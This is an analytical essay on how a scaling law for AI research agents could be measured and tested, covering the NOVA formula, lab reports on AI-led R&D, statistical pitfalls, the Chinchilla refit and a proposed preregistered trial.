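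Human guidance can help with both problems. In NOVA, experts can direct the search, contribute candidates or improve verification. If a mathematician's advice raised the share of new, valid attempts from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the system would make ten times as many discoveries per attempt, and the false share in the earlier example would fall from 90 to 47 per cent. An expert can also suggest an approach that the model wouldn't have tried. Guidance is therefore most valuable once the system has run out of easy discoveries, when a laboratory might otherwise just add compute.

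### How far the NOVA formula applies

The D^α formula follows from its assumptions, but nobody has shown that research meets them. The most important assumption is the Zipf tail. Avestimehr and colleagues don't measure α for mathematics or any other field, and without a value for α the formula can't predict what a larger budget would produce. The derivation also assumes that a roughly constant share of attempts is valid. If a larger share of proofs failed on harder problems, the required budget would rise faster than D^α.

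NOVA treats attempts within each round as independent draws that require equal resources. The Navier–Stokes agents exchanged millions of messages, so their attempts were far from independent. Treating the whole project as one attempt would fit the model better, but the resources used per attempt would then differ by a factor of thousands. The formula also gives every discovery the same weight, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count the same as a minor lemma.

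In the model, discoveries can build on each other only to a small extent. With anchoring, retraining can make a result more likely by only a limited factor. If that factor is 10 and α is 1.5, retraining can raise the number of discoveries from a large budget at most about 4.6-fold, and the exponent stays the same. The flywheel that Zhang and colleagues predicted would need a much stronger effect. In mathematics, a single theorem can sometimes make a hopeless problem manageable. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite the release's theorem on the zeta function. If theorems like this often make others thousands of times easier to prove, the budget needed for each new discovery would grow more slowly than the NOVA formula predicts.

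## How an experiment could establish a scaling law for research

Avestimehr and colleagues' formula needs a value for α, which past results can't supply. A planned experiment could measure such an exponent, provided it could also show that the law is wrong.

### Counting the inputs

An experiment should record five inputs separately: the compute used to train the model, the compute used to run it, the experiments it performs, the hours people spend on it, and the runs that fail. Adding them up in dollars would let a drop in the price of model calls halfway through the study change the scaling exponent, even though the systems worked exactly as before. Anyone who wants the total cost can calculate it from the quantities and a price list.

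Training compute is the easiest input to hold constant, since researchers can freeze the model. To study its effect, they would need several models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) discusses using pretraining loss to track AI progress and points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in research ability, so the record should include every stage of training.

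An agent needs both model calls and experiments, so increasing only one may achieve little, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. The main comparison should increase both in a fixed proportion, so that the total budget can be treated as a single input. Smaller comparisons can then increase each separately to find out which was limiting the agent.

Human hours are hard to measure, as METR (2026) found in a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers. Developers withheld tasks from the trial that they expected AI to accelerate, and some ran several agents at once, so the hours no longer matched the tasks. An experiment on AI scientists can fix the tasks in advance and log every human intervention.

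Counting failed runs lowers the exponent if long runs fail more often than short ones. Suppose that completed 100-hour runs produce ten times as many findings as completed one-hour runs, which gives an exponent of 0.5. If 10 per cent of the short runs and 60 per cent of the long ones crash without producing any findings, the average across all runs rises only 4.4-fold, and the exponent is 0.32. A laboratory needs the lower figure because it also pays for the runs that crash.

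The range of budgets matters at least as much as the number of runs. Suppose an experiment divides 40 independent runs equally among four budgets, and results typically scatter by a factor of two. The 95 per cent interval on the exponent is about ±0.25 if the largest budget is ten times the smallest, and about ±0.08 if it is 1,000 times the smallest. Matching the second figure with the narrower range would take nine times as many runs.

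### Activity and progress

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with agent oversight and compute allocation. Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Campbell (2026) put "leads" in quotation marks in the title of *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

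A share of the work measures activity. If people led as much work as before and Claude's 26 per cent was additional, the total rose by about 35 per cent, since 1/0.74 is about 1.35. If Claude took over projects that people would otherwise have led, the total may not have risen at all. The share also depends on how the company weights different tasks. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. In a simple average of such ratings, tidying a dataset would count as much as choosing what to study.

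Google DeepMind's figures show that AI can write much of a company's code without a visible speed-up in progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. AI may still have contributed to the rise in the index. If ideas were getting harder to find, the index might have risen more slowly without AI, and DeepMind had no comparison group that worked without it.

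Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

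Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work. The two companies also use different indices, which may account for part of the contrast between them.

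Estimating research progress from activity requires a model, and people disagree about which one to use. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to this figure, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

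Surveying researchers also has problems. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because asking how much time it saved can give a different answer. For example, a researcher may save days by using AI to build an interactive dashboard that has little value. An earlier survey of Anthropic's staff had fewer safeguards, and METR (2026) judged that it provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

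### Choosing what to count

An experiment can avoid this dispute by measuring results directly, but each measure has a weakness. Counting findings requires a written rule for what one finding is and for merging duplicates. Measuring benchmark gains requires choosing a scale. An improvement from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy is a gain of five points, a rise of 5.6 per cent or a halving of errors, and each scale gives a different exponent for the scaling law.

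Citations take years to accumulate and measure attention more than truth. AI scientists could also inflate citation counts. A system that writes 1,000 papers with 30 references each adds 30,000 citations to the literature, regardless of the papers' quality.

Replication, in which another group or a program with sealed data repeats the experiment, comes closest to measuring whether a result is true. But trivial results replicate too, and programs are poor at filtering them out because nobody has a formula for importance. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, list several ways to compute novelty, such as the number of bits needed to describe a result under an existing model, but a page of random characters would score very high on that measure. Krenn's group has collected more than 4,000 ratings of AI-generated research ideas from over a hundred leaders of research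 groups, and still can't explain what makes an idea interesting.

The best sign that a finding matters is that later research uses it, and an experiment can measure this without waiting years. After a first round of runs, researchers can start a second round on new questions and give a randomly chosen half of the new runs access to the first round's findings. If the runs with access produce 20 per cent more correct results than the runs without it, that increase measures how much the findings helped later research. The same comparison would test Zhang and colleagues' flywheel.

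### When a few results carry most of the value

Most discoveries are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) found that the top tenth of inventions captured between 48 and 93 per cent of total returns in eight data sets. Citations are slightly less concentrated. *Universality of Citation Distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) found that citations within a field roughly follow a lognormal curve, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal one. With the spread measured in that paper, the top tenth of papers would receive about 44 per cent of the citations.

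This makes averages very unreliable. For a lognormal curve, the number of results needed to estimate the average value within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, is

n = (1.96/0.2)² · (e^(s²) − 1)

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithms. For citations, s² is about 1.3, so n is about 260. The table compares this with the number needed to estimate the median equally well:

| Share of value in the top tenth | Results needed for the average | Results needed for the median |
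|---|---|---|
| 44% | 260 | 150 |
| 70% | 2,400 | 380 |
| 93% | 190,000 | 880 |

No plausible experiment could collect 190,000 results at each budget. The median can be estimated from far fewer, but it doesn't reflect breakthroughs. If ten times the compute doubled the number of major discoveries and left ordinary ones unchanged, the median would hardly move, although the laboratory would be far more productive. A practical compromise is to count the results that pass a fixed standard, and to count separately those that pass a much higher one. With only a few hundred runs, the second count will be small and its exponent uncertain.

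### Runs that share a model

A thousand runs of one model are not a thousand independent researchers. If the model misunderstands a statistical test, every run will misuse it. When the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, n runs carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

| Runs | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
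| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If runs have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent runs never exceeds 1/ρ, however many runs there are. With a correlation of 0.2, a tenfold increase from 100 runs to 1,000 adds almost nothing to the effective number.

If the claim concerns a single frozen model, the model's blind spots are part of what the experiment measures, and further runs do help. A claim about AI scientists in general requires testing more models. *From one environment to many* (2019) analyzes the equivalent problem for experiments in a single environment. As the sample grows, an ordinary confidence interval keeps shrinking until it almost certainly misses the average across environments. A correct interval stops shrinking at a width that depends on how much environments differ.

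Suppose the true exponent varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.1. An experiment with three models can't determine the average exponent to better than about ±0.25, even with unlimited runs. With ten models it can reach ±0.07. The models should come from different developers, since two versions of one model probably share many mistakes. An AI judge built on the model under test would probably share many of that model's mistakes too, and so fail to catch them.

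### The moving frontier

Research also changes which problems are available to work on. A list of 100 questions might contain 50 easy and 50 hard ones. Suppose a small run has a 60 per cent chance of answering each easy question and a 10 per cent chance of answering each hard one, while a run with 100 times the budget has chances of 90 and 20 per cent. On average, the small run would answer 35 questions and the large one 55, which gives a scaling exponent of about 0.1.

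Suppose the laboratory does the small runs first and removes the 35 questions they answer from the list. It then uses the large budget on the remaining 20 easy and 45 hard questions. If its chances on them are unchanged, it answers only 27, fewer than the 35 from the small runs, so more compute seems to have lowered output. Or suppose the laboratory publishes the 35 answers and a developer trains its next model on them. If that model is no better at research but recalls all the published answers, it will score 62 on the full list with the large budget. The same research ability can therefore score 27, 55 or 62, depending on how the 35 answered questions are handled.

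Agents at every budget should get the same questions, with no memory of other runs, and all the runs should take place within a few weeks. The questions should be unpublished, as in Kirgis and colleagues' study, and the agents should search a fixed copy of the literature. If a study has to continue for years with new questions, an old frozen model can serve as a reference. If that model answered 30 per cent of last year's questions and answers 20 per cent of this year's, the questions have become harder.

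### Lessons from fitting language-model laws

Even with good data, the fit can go wrong, as it did in a well-known case. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rechecked the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their training runs. The original data were not public, so they reconstructed 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure. Their fit had a loss floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and an exponent for data of 0.37 instead of 0.28.

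Hoffmann and colleagues reported a suspiciously narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that determines how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about 50 times as wide. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so the narrower range would have required 2,500 times as much data, or about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

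The cause was that the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit. To estimate the uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues had repeated the fit on resampled data, but each repeat also stopped close to where it had started, so the repeats agreed almost perfectly. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added another error, which inflates the data term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

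Because of these errors, the formula implied a ratio of about 70 tokens of text per parameter, whereas the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The correction also roughly halves the predicted advantage of Chinchilla over Gopher. The main conclusion still held because Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached it by two other methods. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) has since confirmed from another of their figures that the range should be more than forty times as wide as reported, and that model size and data should grow together. Anyone who fits a law to AI scientists should publish the individual results, the code and the unrounded constants, so that others can check the fit without having to recover the data from a figure.

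How well a law predicts also depends on which experiments it is based on. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected real experiments on AI models, hid the larger ones, and asked eight AI agents to find laws that would predict their results from the smaller ones. They scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average of the hidden results. When the agents could see all the smaller experiments, their median scores were 0.72 to 0.75. When they could see only some and had to choose which, the medians fell to between 0.24 and 0.57, and nearly a third of the attempts scored zero or less or produced no valid prediction. The cases were difficult because Meng and colleagues had kept only those that a standard power law predicted poorly.

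The agents preferred experiments that needed little compute, and often failed because of it. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict the errors of 22 groups of image models. It obtained eight results in each of four groups that needed little compute, but only two results, both from small experiments, in each of 14 others. It then assumed an exponent of 0.05 for every group. It scored −10.8, and the 14 thinly sampled groups accounted for 96 per cent of the squared error. A few larger experiments in those groups could have exposed the mistake.

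Meng and colleagues also compared simple rules for buying experiments without an agent. With 2 per cent of the full budget, buying only the cheapest experiments in each group gave a median R² of −1.46, while spreading the purchases from cheap to expensive gave about zero. Neither rule produced useful predictions, but spending the money across a wide range of experiments clearly worked better than spending it on many small ones.

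Repeats matter too, because depending on the agent, between 20 and 47 per cent of the tasks had both a good attempt (an R² above zero) and a bad one among three tries. Because tasks from the same source aren't independent, Meng and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole sources. This is also a sensible way to treat research questions from the same laboratory.

### A trial that could refute a law

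Such a trial could use 120 machine-learning questions, six from each of 20 research groups that have answered them but not yet published the answers. Each question should allow a useful first experiment for under a dollar and come with sealed data for a final test. Open-weight models are the best choice because researchers can keep an exact copy that nobody can update or withdraw. They are also cheap. Deng and colleagues ran ten iterations of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for less than half a dollar per task.

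Every run would use the same harness and start from the same copy of the literature. People could restart a crashed machine but give no advice. A fixed quantity of model calls and GPU time would make up one unit, worth about $1 at the start of the trial. The last column shows the results to expect from one model if a tenth of the $1 runs produce an accepted finding and the exponent is 0.3:

| Budget per run | Runs per question | Total runs | Expected findings |
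|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | 240 | 24 |
| $10 | 2 | 240 | 48 |
| $100 | 2 | 240 | 96 |
| $1,000 | 2 | 240 | 191 |
| $10,000 (held out) | 1 | 120 | 190 |

The computing would cost about $1.5 million per model, most of it for the held-out runs. Three models from different developers would cost about $4.4 million, less than a third of what OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project would have cost at public prices. Eight more $100 runs on each of 30 questions would add $24,000 per model and allow a comparison of ten short searches with one long search at the same total cost.

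A program would first rerun each claimed result with new random seeds and the sealed data. Two experts from outside the 20 groups would then judge the claims that were reproduced, using a written definition of a finding, and a third would settle disagreements. The reports would all have the same format and length, with nothing to indicate the model or the budget. The organisers would plant errors in some of them to measure how often the judges accept false findings. The judges would also guess the budget behind each report. With five budgets, random guesses would be right about 20 per cent of the time, so a much higher rate would mean the blinding had failed.

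Before the $10,000 runs begin, the researchers would fit the law to the results from the smaller budgets and register the formula, the code and a forecast. They would also register forecasts from a logarithmic curve and from one that plateaus. The second batch of reports given to the judges should include some from the first, so that the researchers can detect any change in the judges' standards.

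If the counts have twice the variance expected of independent events, runs at the four smaller budgets would estimate an exponent of 0.3 to within about 0.07. The forecast for the held-out runs would be 190 findings, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 130 to 275. If output stopped growing at $1,000 per run, the held-out runs would produce only about 95 findings, which is below the interval, so the law would have failed. A much wider interval would make the forecast almost impossible to refute, so the researchers should agree beforehand to call the trial inconclusive if the interval extends below half or above double the central figure.

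A count inside the interval would support the power law only if the logarithmic and plateau curves had predicted the count less accurately. Even then, the law would apply only to these models, this harness and this kind of question. The next test would keep the exponent fixed and forecast results on 120 questions from another field, where it would be easy to repeat DeepSeek V4 Pro's mistake.
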